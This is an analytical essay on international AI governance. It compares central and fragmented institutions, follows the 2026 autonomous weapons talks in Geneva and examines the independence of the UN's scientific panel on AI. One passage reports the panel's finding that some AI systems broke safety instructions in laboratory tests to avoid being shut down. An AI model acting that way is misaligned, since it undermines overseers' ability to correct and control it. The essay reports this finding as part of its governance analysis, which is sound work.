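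A universal body can also apply its more demanding rules to only some members. Every state might accept a common definition of a serious AI incident and a duty to report one, while those with large AI industries also accept inspections. This keeps all states in the body without limiting every obligation to what the most reluctant state will accept. But states with large AI industries would have to agree that they belong in the stricter category.

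### Can the leading states ignore them?

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a Security Council meeting on frontier AI in September 2026 that talks between countries must not "drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation. Participants in the Brookings discussion doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much unless the United States and China first cooperated on specific problems.

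Supporters of universal forums reply that shared norms and evidence can come before binding rules. States first agree on what counts as an incident or an adequate test. They then report their findings in the same terms, which makes it harder for a developer to dismiss a fault as a local problem. Governments can write the common standard into their laws and purchasing contracts. A company that wants to sell in many of those countries then has a reason to meet the standard, whatever its own government thinks of the UN. A treaty may follow once states are familiar with much of its content.

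Declarations by the UN General Assembly have led to binding treaties before, though at very different speeds. The Assembly adopted a declaration of principles on outer space in December 1963, and the Outer Space Treaty opened for signature in January 1967. It adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, but the two binding covenants based on it did not enter into force until 1976. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted the space treaty, while powerful states were less willing to be bound by the human rights covenants.

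Even the faster of these timetables may be too slow for AI. The UN scientific panel's first report found that the software tasks AI agents can handle were doubling roughly every four to seven months. At that rate, they would multiply by about 35 to 500 over three years. Governments that hope to move from principles to a treaty would therefore need to rely heavily on national laws and purchasing rules in the meantime, and many do not yet have the staff to enforce either.

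## Does one body coordinate better than many?

Supporters of a strong central body and supporters of a regime complex each think their design would better stop states and institutions from working against one another. In 2020, Cihon and colleagues studied the history of trade, environmental and security institutions to see which design coordinates better. A companion article from the same year, *Fragmentation and the Future*, applies the same reasoning to high-level machine intelligence, machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

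### Six considerations

| Consideration | Favours | Reason | Historical example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political power | One body | Concentrated authority influences states and other institutions | Trade rules affect what environmental treaties contain |
| Efficiency and participation | One body | One set of meetings, reports and staff costs less | Hundreds of environmental agreements overlap |
| Slowness and brittleness | Many bodies | A large institution takes long to create and is hard to reform | The International Labour Organization struggled to change its rule-making in the 1990s |
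| Breadth and depth | Many bodies | A major power may accept one part of a package but refuse the whole | A US-led climate partnership won pledges from states outside Kyoto's limits |
| Forum shopping | Depends on design | Changing forums can break a deadlock or evade a rule | Intellectual property; landmines |
| Policy coordination | Depends on design | One body can impose consistency, but several can also adjust to one another | Trade treaties came together over decades |

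Every extra forum requires more travel, more reports and another secretariat with its own machine-learning specialists, who are scarce. A single body may be cheaper to lobby, but when there are many bodies, only rich governments and companies can send people to all of them.

Forum shopping means trying to get a preferred outcome by moving an issue to a friendlier organisation, leaving a hostile one, setting up a new one or playing several off against each other. A government might also choose a forum with no power so that it can tell voters it is acting.

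Talks on a central body for a new technology tend to drag on when a few states have much larger stakes in the technology than the rest, or when some parties know much more about it than others, and both are true of AI.

Cihon and colleagues conclude that a well-designed central body covering a coherent set of issues could do good, but that locking in a bad one might be "a fate worse than fragmentation". For now, they recommend monitoring whether existing institutions are organising themselves. Their advice is sensible, but it makes the theory hard to test, because defenders of a central body that fails can always say it was badly designed.

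### What the trade and environmental cases support

The clearest example of institutions working against each other concerns refrigerants. As countries phased out ozone-damaging chemicals under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, manufacturers replaced many of them with hydrofluorocarbons, or HFCs. These spare the ozone layer but are potent greenhouse gases. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 included HFCs among the gases that rich countries had to limit, so one treaty encouraged a product that another was meant to reduce. No institution had the authority to settle the contradiction. It lasted until October 2016, when the parties to the Montreal Protocol met in Kigali, Rwanda, and agreed to phase HFCs down over several decades. (Cihon and colleagues give the year as 2015.)

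The long delay supports their view that fragmentation has drawbacks. But a single environmental authority might have made the same choice in 1987, when the damage to the ozone layer was urgent and there were few substitutes. The remedy also came from a specialised treaty, whose members could add HFCs to their existing system of timetables. A duty to consult climate experts might have brought the change forward without a central body.

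The World Trade Organization shows that a central body can influence negotiations outside its own field. One of its basic rules is that a member must normally give all other members the best trading terms it gives to any. Negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of breaking such rules, a pattern scholars call a chilling effect. Cihon and colleagues rightly count this as evidence that centralisation brings power, but it is weaker evidence of good coordination, because trade and environmental rules stayed consistent only when environmental negotiators gave up one of their few means of enforcement.

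The chilling effect also has limits, since from 2033 the Kigali Amendment will ban trade in HFCs with countries that haven't joined it. If AI negotiators adopted Trager and colleagues' plan to refuse imports from uncertified countries, they would face a similar choice between asking for an exemption from trade rules, risking a legal challenge and dropping the penalty.

The history of intellectual property shows how developed states can benefit when states can choose among forums. The UN Conference on Trade and Development, where developing countries had a strong voice, tried to deal with intellectual property in trade. Developed states resisted and pushed the issue towards the World Intellectual Property Organization, then into the WTO with its threat of trade retaliation, over developing countries' protests. The United States has led most successful shifts between forums.

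Cihon and colleagues suggest that a well-designed central body could deter forum shopping. In this case, however, developed states shopped for the strongest body available because rules made there were worth more. Governments could likewise try to bring issues such as copyright to a powerful AI institution, even if its founders never meant it to handle them. Weaker states can change forums too, as developing countries did when they used the biodiversity convention to claim rights over plant genes.

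Trade is also the best example of scattered institutions growing into one. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) of 1947 and many smaller treaties gradually converged on the WTO, which opened in 1995. Forum shopping and inaction were common during those 48 years.

Centralisation did not make the result secure either. In December 2019 the WTO's appeals body lost its ability to hear new cases because the United States had blocked the appointment of judges. A country that loses a dispute can now leave the case unresolved by appealing. Cihon and colleagues accept that the WTO may owe its strength more to American support than to its structure, and the collapse of the appeals body fits that explanation.

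### Why the cases cannot settle the question

Powerful states influence both how an institution is designed and whether it works. If Keohane and Victor are right that single institutions arise mainly where powerful states already agree, comparing successful central bodies with struggling scattered ones may only show where those states agreed. Sorting four cases by the attitude of leading states shows this problem.

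| | Mostly one institution | Several institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Leading states broadly in favour | Trade after 1995: binding rulings until 2019 | Trade before 1995: large tariff cuts |
| Leading states opposed or divided | The atomic plan of 1946: never built | The landmine ban: strict, but without several major powers |

Results varied more with the support of leading states than with the choice between one body and several. Where leading states were in favour, both structures achieved a good deal. Where they were not, the separate landmine treaty did better than the single atomic authority, which was never created. Four hand-picked cases cannot establish a general rule, but they show why the effects of structure and power need to be separated.

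The choice of cases also affects the answer. *Learning from the past for designing AI global governance systems* (Greenspon, 2020) asks a similar question using eleven examples, including the 1975 Asilomar conference on genetic engineering, a forest certification scheme and a shared audit programme for medical devices. Greenspon finds arrangements that work at several levels attractive, but says that most of his examples were successes, and a list of successes cannot show what separates them from failures.

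A larger sample would help, but there may not be enough institutions to study. Suppose that central bodies succeed 60 percent of the time and scattered arrangements 40 percent. A study would need about 95 of each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. If the success rates were 80 and 40 percent, about 20 of each would be enough. Even that many would be hard to find, because the cases would have to be similar in features that Greenspon thinks should shape the design, such as the role of companies, the importance of national security and the ease of escaping regulation.

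The best statistical evidence concerns treaties rather than whole arrangements of institutions. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 224 studies and found that only trade and finance treaties consistently achieved their aims. Enforcement mechanisms were the only feature negotiators can change that showed potential to make treaties in other fields more effective. The review did not test centralisation directly, but it suggests that an institution's ability to enforce its rules may matter more than how many other institutions work on the same subject.

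### Autonomous weapons and the rule of consensus

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without human intervention. States have discussed them for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The convention is a framework with five protocols, each covering one kind of weapon, such as blinding lasers. A state can accept some protocols and refuse others. But the parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new protocol.

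Support for negotiating new rules on lethal autonomous weapons grew quickly. In September 2025, 42 countries said that an expert group's draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later the number had passed 70 (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). Nearly 130 countries then agreed on a text defining the weapons (Geo News, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2026). In late October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject (Løvold, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, 2026).

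The parties met in Geneva from 16 November to decide whether to start negotiating. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had asked for 25 days of talks and a draft protocol in 2027. A Peruvian ambassador due to chair one of the conference's committees had proposed 30 days over two years.

Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and blocked formal negotiations all week, so delegates talked informally. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text weakened in the last two days. Løvold writes for Lex International, which campaigns for international law, but news agencies reported the same outcome.

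| Time | What the draft proposed |
|---|---|
| Start of the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", largely to spell out existing law |
| Friday night | Work on an instrument with binding and non-binding parts |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument that includes "prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions |

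The parties accepted the last version. An expert group will work on the text in 2027 and 2028, and only then will states decide whether it should be binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the conference's Swiss president called this a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Guterres had wanted negotiations to begin in 2026, so the talks missed his timetable.

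Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons, and the United States preferred voluntary norms. Two European diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. Even so, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 states that supported such rules or were open to negotiating them.

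This outcome is weak evidence against a single forum because it resulted mostly from the decision rule. A single forum that could start negotiations by a two-thirds vote might have reached a different result. The case also complicates Cihon and colleagues' recommendation of a modular organisation, to which states can add parts as technology changes. The weapons convention already has that form, and a state that dislikes a new protocol need not join it. Modular design helps only if the members who want a new part can add it over others' objections.

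### When leaving the forum helps

Campaigners could follow the example of the landmine ban. In 1996 the parties to the same convention restricted the use of landmines but could not agree to ban them. Canada invited willing states to negotiate separately, and fourteen months later governments signed a treaty in Ottawa banning anti-personnel mines. More than 160 states eventually joined. Cihon and colleagues use the episode to show that forum shopping can speed up progress.

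The Ottawa treaty's supporters got their ban on anti-personnel mines by going ahead without the United States, Russia and China, none of which has joined. The ban proved less secure than it seemed when, in 2025, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they were leaving because of the threat from Russia. A state has a strong reason to reconsider its membership when a well-armed neighbour is outside the ban.

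The threat of leaving can also produce a better result inside the original forum. Suppose an objecting state would lose *b* under binding rules negotiated there and *m*, in reputation and influence over the text, under a treaty made elsewhere. If it thinks the others will leave with probability *p*, it does better to give way only if *pm* > *b*. When *m* is one and a half times *b*, the threat works once the state thinks departure is more than 67 percent likely. If *m* is less than *b*, the threat fails even when the state is certain the others will leave.

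Advocates of a weapons treaty did little to raise *p* before the conference. The Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026) describes a September forum in New York at which ministers and UN officials called for talks inside the convention. On the final night in Geneva, according to a Brazilian diplomat, countries that wanted rules softened their position because they feared going home with nothing. An objector who saw this had little reason to expect those countries to walk out.

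Now that the Geneva conference is over, Løvold argues that states serious about binding rules must pursue them elsewhere. The UN General Assembly is one possibility, since it can open negotiations by majority vote. It did so for the 2017 nuclear ban treaty, which no nuclear-armed state has joined. The ICRC's president raised human control over weapons in the Security Council on 24 November, but the Council is less promising because Russia and the United States also have vetoes there.

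A separate treaty on autonomous weapons could still stop many countries from buying, making or exporting them, but it would do much less about the arsenals of states that didn't join. Cihon and colleagues mention another suggestion, which is to split the subject into separate treaties on testing, legal responsibility and limits on use, in the hope that military powers would ratify at least some. A treaty on testing might be the easiest for them to accept because commanders also want weapons that work as intended.

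### Is AI governance organising itself?

Cihon and colleagues proposed monitoring a regime complex by asking how far its institutions contradict each other, whether they take steps to complement each other, and whether they fill gaps without being told to. Events in 2025 and 2026 partly answer these questions.

| Question | Signs of progress | Signs of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | Kazakhstan could join both American- and Chinese-led groups | The EU makes duties binding that the United States leaves voluntary |
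| Coordination | Safety institutes test the same models; the Global Partnership on AI became part of the OECD's work | The G7 leaders' texts at Évian did not mention the G7's own reporting framework |
| Filling gaps | The United States and China agreed on a channel for AI incidents | No body inspects developers worldwide; binding weapons rules remain undecided |

The low level of open conflict offers limited reassurance, because vague and voluntary texts, such as the G20's broad principle of fairness in AI, require so little that they seldom contradict one another. Conflict might therefore increase as governance improves, since precise rules can clash more easily. Anyone who monitors conflict should also record how demanding the rules are.

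Coordination does happen, but mostly on tasks that take few resources, such as sharing definitions and test methods. Gap-filling is the weakest of the three. In 2020, Cihon and colleagues named AI-enabled cyber warfare and high-level machine intelligence as problems that international law did not clearly cover. As of 2026, neither has its own treaty, although AI systems have become far more capable.

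The governments that left these gaps open would also have to approve a central AI body and give it powers, so the failure of scattered institutions to fill the gaps does not show that AI needs one. Russia and the United States would not accept binding weapons rules more readily just because a new organisation proposed them. Centralisation would help more with problems that governments want to solve but handle inefficiently, such as duplicate tests, incompatible incident reports and the burden of attending too many meetings.

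The monitoring method needs better measures. Cihon and colleagues suggest surveys of experts, analysis of how institutions cite one another and software that looks for contradictions between texts. These could show whether institutions are becoming more consistent on paper, but not whether a developer delayed a dangerous model or a government changed how it uses a weapon.

### What evidence would settle it

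Researchers would learn most from cases in which the structure changes while the states and the technology stay much the same, such as the move from GATT to the WTO. A study could compare how well governments complied with rulings before 1995, after 1995, and after the appeals body stopped working in 2019. If compliance rose after 1995 on issues where the largest economies' interests had not changed, that would be good evidence for centralisation. But the WTO also gained stronger enforcement, so the study would have to look for rules that moved into it without gaining new penalties.

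Researchers also need to record what powerful states want before an institution exists. Otherwise they may infer a state's interests from its later behaviour and then use those interests to explain that behaviour. Autonomous weapons offer an unusual opportunity to do this because governments have recorded their positions in the October vote and a week of competing drafts.

By the end of 2028 the expert group will have produced a binding protocol, a voluntary text or nothing, and some states may have started a treaty elsewhere. If an outside treaty changes how even non-members use these weapons, that would support having several institutions. If the United States and Russia accept limits only in the forum where they hold a veto, a single inclusive body would look more useful despite its slowness. If their practice stays the same under every arrangement, the number of institutions probably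 was not the main obstacle.

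## Can a body stay independent of its most powerful members?

Russia and the United States weakened the text on autonomous weapons by objecting to it openly, but much political influence is less visible. A government can often get the finding it wants from a technical body by choosing who works there, deciding what they study or leaving them unsure of next year's budget.

### Six channels of influence

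A government can influence a body before its work begins by choosing a sympathetic head, and it will then seldom need to give that person orders. By custom, the World Bank's president is an American and the IMF's managing director is a European, although neither institution's rules require it.

Powerful members can also gain influence gradually through funding. Members pay assessed contributions according to a formula, but they can add voluntary contributions and earmark them for projects they like. In 2020 and 2021, assessed contributions covered less than a fifth of the World Health Organization's budget, and donors earmarked most of the rest. A programme could therefore shrink for lack of donors even if the members had voted for it.

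Governments that control a body's agenda can keep a subject out of its work. The UN's scientific panel on AI, for example, is not allowed to study military uses.

If governments must approve the wording of a report, any one of them can withhold approval until the authors drop a finding, without having to show that the finding is wrong.

Staff can come under personal pressure too. In February 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, and later on several of the court's judges.

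Finally, a member can threaten to leave. The threat is strongest when the other members cannot replace its money or expertise. Officials may soften their work to keep a member from leaving, even when nobody has mentioned the possibility.

If a body closes one channel of influence, its powerful members can apply pressure through another. Companies can also use some of these channels, especially appointments and money, to capture a body that should oversee them.

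### Why authority attracts pressure

Giving a body binding powers makes influence over it more valuable. Suppose a favourable decision would be worth $1 billion to a government, and lobbying would raise its chance of getting one by five percentage points. The lobbying is then worth up to $50 million if the decision is binding, but only up to $5 million if the decision is advice that states follow one time in ten.

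The UN Security Council offers a way to test this reasoning, because ten of its fifteen members hold temporary two-year seats. In *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (2006), Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker found that when a country took one of these seats, the aid it received from the United States rose by 59 percent and the aid it received from the UN rose by 8 percent. The increase was larger in years of major diplomatic events, when a vote mattered more. The extra UN aid seemed to come mainly through UNICEF, the children's agency, over which the United States has long had great influence.

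Axel Dreher, Jan-Egbert Sturm and James Vreeland looked for the same pattern in lending.

| Subject and year of study | Data | Result for temporary Council members |
|---|---|---|
| World Bank projects (2009) | 157 countries, 1970–2004 | More projects, but not larger loans |
| IMF programmes (2009) | 197 countries, 1951–2004 | More likely to take part in a programme |
| IMF loan conditions (2015) | Up to 314 loan arrangements with 101 countries, 1992–2008 | About 30 percent fewer policy conditions |

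The likely explanation is that the largest shareholders of the two lenders wanted friendly governments on the Council. The researchers controlled for economic and political differences between countries, but Council seats are not assigned at random, and a government with good relations with the United States might be better at winning both a seat and a loan. Kuziemko and Werker found that aid rose around a country's election to the Council and fell after it left, which makes this less likely to be the whole explanation. The studies provide less evidence on whether the money changed any votes.

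Powerful states have used one international institution to gain influence in another. They could do the same with a body that shared out computing power, using it to reward countries for their votes on unrelated matters. A published allocation formula would make such favours easier to detect.

### Governments and the climate panel's summaries

Scientists write the long reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Governments then approve the short summary for policymakers line by line and by consensus. The scientists attend and can reject wording that contradicts the full report, but they cannot make governments accept a sentence.

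In April 2014 governments met in Berlin to approve a summary on how to cut emissions. Robert Stavins, an economist who had helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, wrote in an open letter that governments would accept his section only after the authors deleted almost 75 percent of it, including nearly all the examples. The summary also lost figures that grouped countries' emissions by income. The full report kept the material, so the process hid findings from readers of the summary without falsifying them.

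Approval also makes it harder for a government to dismiss the science later, because it has accepted every line of the summary. Tony Oweke represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, he writes that a scientific body loses credibility if governments are too involved, but policymakers may ignore it if it is completely cut off from them. The climate panel's method is also slow. Its cycles last six to seven years, and Oweke reports that approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised.

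### The removal of José Bustani

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons inspects chemical plants and oversees the destruction of chemical weapons. In 2000, its members unanimously re-elected the Brazilian diplomat José Bustani as its head for a term ending in 2005. In 2002, the United States called for his removal, accusing him of mismanaging money and staff. Bustani said the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons treaty. Inspectors would then have gone to Iraq while the United States was making its case for war.

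A special conference of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons dismissed its director-general, José Bustani, in April 2002 by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. Fewer than half of the 98 participating states voted for removal, but abstentions did not count towards the required two-thirds majority. The United States paid 22 percent of the organisation's budget, so the other members had to consider what would happen if it stopped paying.

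In 2003 the International Labour Organization's administrative tribunal, which hears employment cases from many international bodies, found Bustani's dismissal unlawful. It reasoned that officials could not resist political pressure if members could end their appointments at will. The tribunal awarded him his lost pay and 50,000 euros in damages, but he did not get his job back. The ruling may deter later dismissals, but compensation costs a powerful state little if it already has the change of leadership it wanted.

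### When the United States leaves

President Trump began withdrawing from several international bodies and agreements on his first day back in office in January 2025.

| Body or agreement | Timing | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| World Health Organization | Ordered in January 2025; took effect in January 2026 | Lost its largest donor and cut its planned 2026–27 budget by 21 percent |
| Paris Agreement | Ordered in January 2025; took effect in January 2026 | The United States no longer has duties under it |
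| UNESCO | Announced in July 2025; due to take effect on 31 December 2026 | Will lose about 8 percent of its budget |
| 66 organisations, 31 of them in the UN system | Ordered in January 2026 | Covers the IPCC and the UN climate convention; the convention requires a year's notice |

The effects of losing American money depended heavily on how much each body relied on it. The World Health Organization planned to cut nearly a quarter of its jobs by mid-2026. UNESCO was less exposed because it had found other donors after the United States stopped paying its dues in 2011.

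A government that leaves also gives up influence. The World Health Organization's members adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025 even though the United States had abandoned the talks. They postponed the hardest part, which was how to share pathogen samples and the vaccines developed from them. In a body that works by consensus, such as the IPCC, a member that has left can no longer block a sentence in a report. A threat to leave may therefore influence a body more than leaving does, at least if the body can survive without that member's money.

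### How the UN chose its AI panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI without a vote in August 2025 and tried to protect it from several of these channels of influence. Under the Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), 40 experts serve in a personal capacity for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and none may work for the UN. All members must disclose conflicts of interest when nominated and throughout their term.

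Negotiators disagreed over how independent the panel should be from governments. According to Oweke, developing countries wanted governments to give the panel some guidance and have more say in nominations, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Both sides wanted to keep technology companies from influencing the panel.

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the panel, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The Secretary-General chose 40 and put them to the Assembly as a single list. The panel has 19 women and 21 men from 37 countries, with two members each from the United States, China and Germany.

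The United States demanded a recorded vote on the list in February 2026. Only the United States and Paraguay voted no, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records the American complaint that the panel was a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Ukraine supported the panel but objected to Russia's nominee, alleging links to state institutions, including a state-owned bank. Because the Assembly voted on the list as a whole, governments could not reject individual scientists, and Ukraine's objection never received a separate vote.

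### The report of July 2026

The panel first met in March and published its report on 1 July, just before the UN's Global Dialogue on AI. Its members split into seven working groups, whose meetings and drafts were open to the whole panel. Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist, chairs the panel with the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. She told governments in the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026) that, because the report reflected agreement among 40 people, they were getting "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling".

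The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) describes rapid progress in AI and real benefits in science and health. It also warns that nobody has reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems, and that some systems have broken safety instructions in laboratory tests to avoid being shut down. The panel found more than 40 types of governance instrument but little evidence of how well they work. It said the evidence on jobs and economic growth did not yet support confident conclusions.

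The panel deliberately recommended no policies. At the launch, a reporter asked why it had not called for an international body to examine new models before release. Bengio answered that recommendations would politicise the panel's work and make it harder to provide evidence, according to a United Nations transcript. He argued that people distort facts when they mix them with their preferences, citing the disputes over IPCC summaries as an example. Ressa said that avoiding prescriptions made the report "usable in Washington and Beijing and Manila".

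Another reporter objected that the IPCC had spent decades describing climate science without getting governments to do enough. Bengio replied that the Global Dialogue existed to discuss policy and that scientists could campaign outside the panel, as he and Ressa did. Keeping the panel's scientific work separate from policy and campaigning is reasonable but hard. The report calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" for talks among developers, states and scientists, which is close to a recommendation. A government that dislikes the co-chairs' campaigning may also use it to dismiss their findings.

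### Criticism of the panel's independence

A week after the launch, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden published the most detailed criticism, *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026). They said they had found no evidence of capture, but that outsiders could not check for it. The panel's report names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth), but gives no amounts or conditions and includes no declarations of members' interests.

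They also objected to how the panel handled disagreement and evidence. Its mandate was to record consensus and disagreement, but the report presents a broad consensus and notes only that members need not endorse every point. The report warns about safety tests that developers run on their own systems, but relies heavily on evidence from developers and people close to them. Tucker and colleagues asked why frontier AI and catastrophic risk received more attention than the harms of existing systems. They said this emphasis matched the interests of prominent members, but did not question those members' integrity. One of the critics, Virginia Dignum, had served on the UN advisory group that proposed the panel.

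A related concern is that four of the 40 members, by Oweke's count, work mainly for large American technology companies. Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026) names one at Google DeepMind and one at Microsoft. Four people cannot outvote 36, but they may have more influence in a group that seeks consensus, especially if they know more about AI systems than the other members.

In September the dispute turned to the panel's funders. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) alleged close ties between the panel and donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed, and reported that the UN had acknowledged conflicts of interest. Such ties strengthen the case for publishing each member's interests, though they do not show that anyone changed a finding.

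The United Nations has answered some of the critics' questions. It says the panel's findings are not subject to UN review or approval, so governments do not edit them as they do the climate summaries. Staff who help with drafting answer to the panel on content. In June Ressa had also acknowledged the pull of governments and of a field largely funded by industry, but said the panel had "held the line". Outsiders still cannot tell from these statements what the members' interests are or who had to withdraw from which discussion.

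The secretariat is another weak point. Oweke recalls that governments wanted it to draw on several agencies rather than be entrusted to the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. That office coordinates it anyway, with staff from other agencies. The office's head, Amandeep Singh Gill, also promotes the Secretary-General's proposed framework for AI risks, so he supports the scientists while advocating a policy that their findings might help or hurt.

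Bengio, the UN panel's leading figure, also chairs the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the main alternative source of international advice on AI. For that report, 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated an adviser, while the experts kept full control of the text. Participants in a July discussion at Brookings thought the two reports had helped forums converge on the same risks. Agreement between the reports is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected groups would be, because they share a leading figure and the UN panel repeatedly cites the earlier report.

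### The case for open dispute

Some scholars think that efforts to keep politics out of technical bodies only hide it. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists make value judgements whenever they decide that the evidence is strong enough. Suppose a false alarm about an AI system would do harm *F* and a missed danger would do harm *M*. A panel that wants to minimise expected harm should issue a warning when the probability of danger exceeds *F*/(*F* + *M*). This threshold is 50 percent if the two harms are equal, and about 9 percent if missing the danger would be ten times worse. Two panels could therefore read the same evidence and disagree about whether to warn, because one cares more about lost innovation.

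The deleted IPCC figures grouped countries by income, which may look like a neutral way to present emissions but can suggest which countries should cut more. Navroz Dubash and two others who helped write the climate report argued in *Science* in 2014 that such choices have political implications. On this view, governments were right to contest the figures, though publishing several groupings would have served readers better than deleting the figures.

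Salvaggio (2026) argues in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* that the panel's definition of AI contains a hidden judgement. By describing AI as machine systems that perceive, learn and act, the definition can draw attention away from the people who design and deploy them.

Open dispute can also make a body more legitimate, because others can judge the objections. Ukraine objected on the public record to the Russian nominee, and the United States objected to the whole panel. If members had settled the list privately, the process would have looked more harmonious, but the public would have learned less about their disagreements.

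But dispute improves a body only if participants must give reasons and cannot simply remove what they dislike. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a compromise in which a separate advisory council would review the panel's annual report and could add footnotes. A similar right would let governments record their objections without changing the scientists' text. Tucker and colleagues want the scientists to record their own disagreements too, by publishing competing views and their confidence in each.

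### Comparing the safeguards

| Safeguard | Pressure it reduces | How a powerful member can get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed terms | Threats to an official's job | Force the official out anyway, or close the body |
| Assessed funding | Earmarked donations | Pay late, or leave |
| Conflict-of-interest rules | Partial appointments and capture | Keep the disclosures secret |
| Separating findings from decisions | Editing by governments | Narrow the mandate, or ignore the findings |

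Fixed terms protect independence most when officials cannot seek reappointment and their terms end at different times. The terms of all 40 AI panel members end on 11 February 2029. The General Assembly may decide whether to continue the panel's terms of reference at the session that begins in September 2027. The members' positions are therefore more secure than the panel itself, and they will write their next reports knowing that governments may soon decide its future.

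The panel has no assessed budget of its own. The UN supports it from existing resources and donations. Bengio asked for money for more in-person meetings when he briefed governments in June. Tucker and colleagues recommend pooling the donations so that no donor's money pays for a particular piece of work.

Assessed funding would be safer, but it depends on members paying. Under the UN Charter, a state loses its vote in the General Assembly only when it owes at least two years' contributions. A reserve would help the body avoid cuts when a member stops paying. If that member provided 22 percent of the budget and the others needed two years to make up the difference, the reserve would have to equal 44 percent of a year's budget. Capping each member's share at 10 percent would reduce the reserve needed to 20 percent, though the other members would have to pay more from the start.

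The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations of interests in a searchable database, while the IPCC keeps them confidential and has a committee review them. Publication suits the AI panel better because so many AI experts work for companies. Barring everyone with industry ties would deprive the panel of knowledge it needs. Members could instead publish their ties and stay out of drafting any passage about their employer or its rivals, as long as someone else decides when they must stay out.

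Separating findings from decisions protects the wording of a report better than any of the other safeguards, and it has few drawbacks. It is also the easiest safeguard for a powerful state to accept, because the state can still choose to do nothing. The protection is weaker for a body that inspects or penalises, since its findings can trigger a decision even when the two are formally separate. Such a body needs secure funding and job security for its staff before it first accuses a powerful member.

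## Can a body inspect a technology without exposing secrets?

Inspectors with secure jobs and steady funding still need a government to let them in. Even a government that has kept its promises may refuse, because an inspector looking for banned weapons at a military base will also see how well the base is defended. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this problem is the main reason states seldom agree to limit their weapons.

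### A floor and a ceiling on disclosure

Their model has two states. One might secretly build weapons, while the other watches and can respond with sanctions, an attack or more weapons of its own. If the first state opens itself to inspection, the second is more likely to catch it cheating but may also learn things that would help in a war. An agreement must therefore meet two conditions on the same level of openness:

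- The transparency requirement is a floor. The inspected state must be open enough that cheating does not pay.
- The security requirement is a ceiling. The state must not be so open that its rival would rather exploit what it learns than keep the agreement.

An agreement with inspections can work only if the information needed to verify compliance is no more than a state can reveal without endangering its security. If spies and satellites can gather that information on their own, the states don't need inspections.

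In a simplified version, inspectors catch a cheat with probability *x*. The cheat gains *G* if undetected and loses *L* if caught, so cheating has no expected gain when *x* is at least *G*/(*G* + *L*). The rival gains *D* by keeping the agreement, or *mx* by exploiting what the inspections reveal, so it keeps the agreement when *x* is at most *D*/*m*. The table uses *G* = 3, *L* = 2 and *D* = 4.

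| Inspected sites | *m* | Floor | Ceiling | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few other secrets nearby | 5 | 60 percent | 80 percent | Any level from 60 to 80 percent works |
| Many other secrets nearby | 10 | 60 percent | 40 percent | No level works |

Negotiators could make the agreement in the bottom row workable by limiting something less decisive. If *G* fell to 1, the floor would drop to 33 percent, below the ceiling. They could also find methods that reveal half as much for the same chance of detection, which would halve *m* and raise the ceiling to 80 percent.

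In Coe and Vaynman's model, if inspections revealed nothing of military value, two rivals could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, because they could make the inspections thorough enough. Fear of cheating alone therefore cannot explain why arms control is rare.

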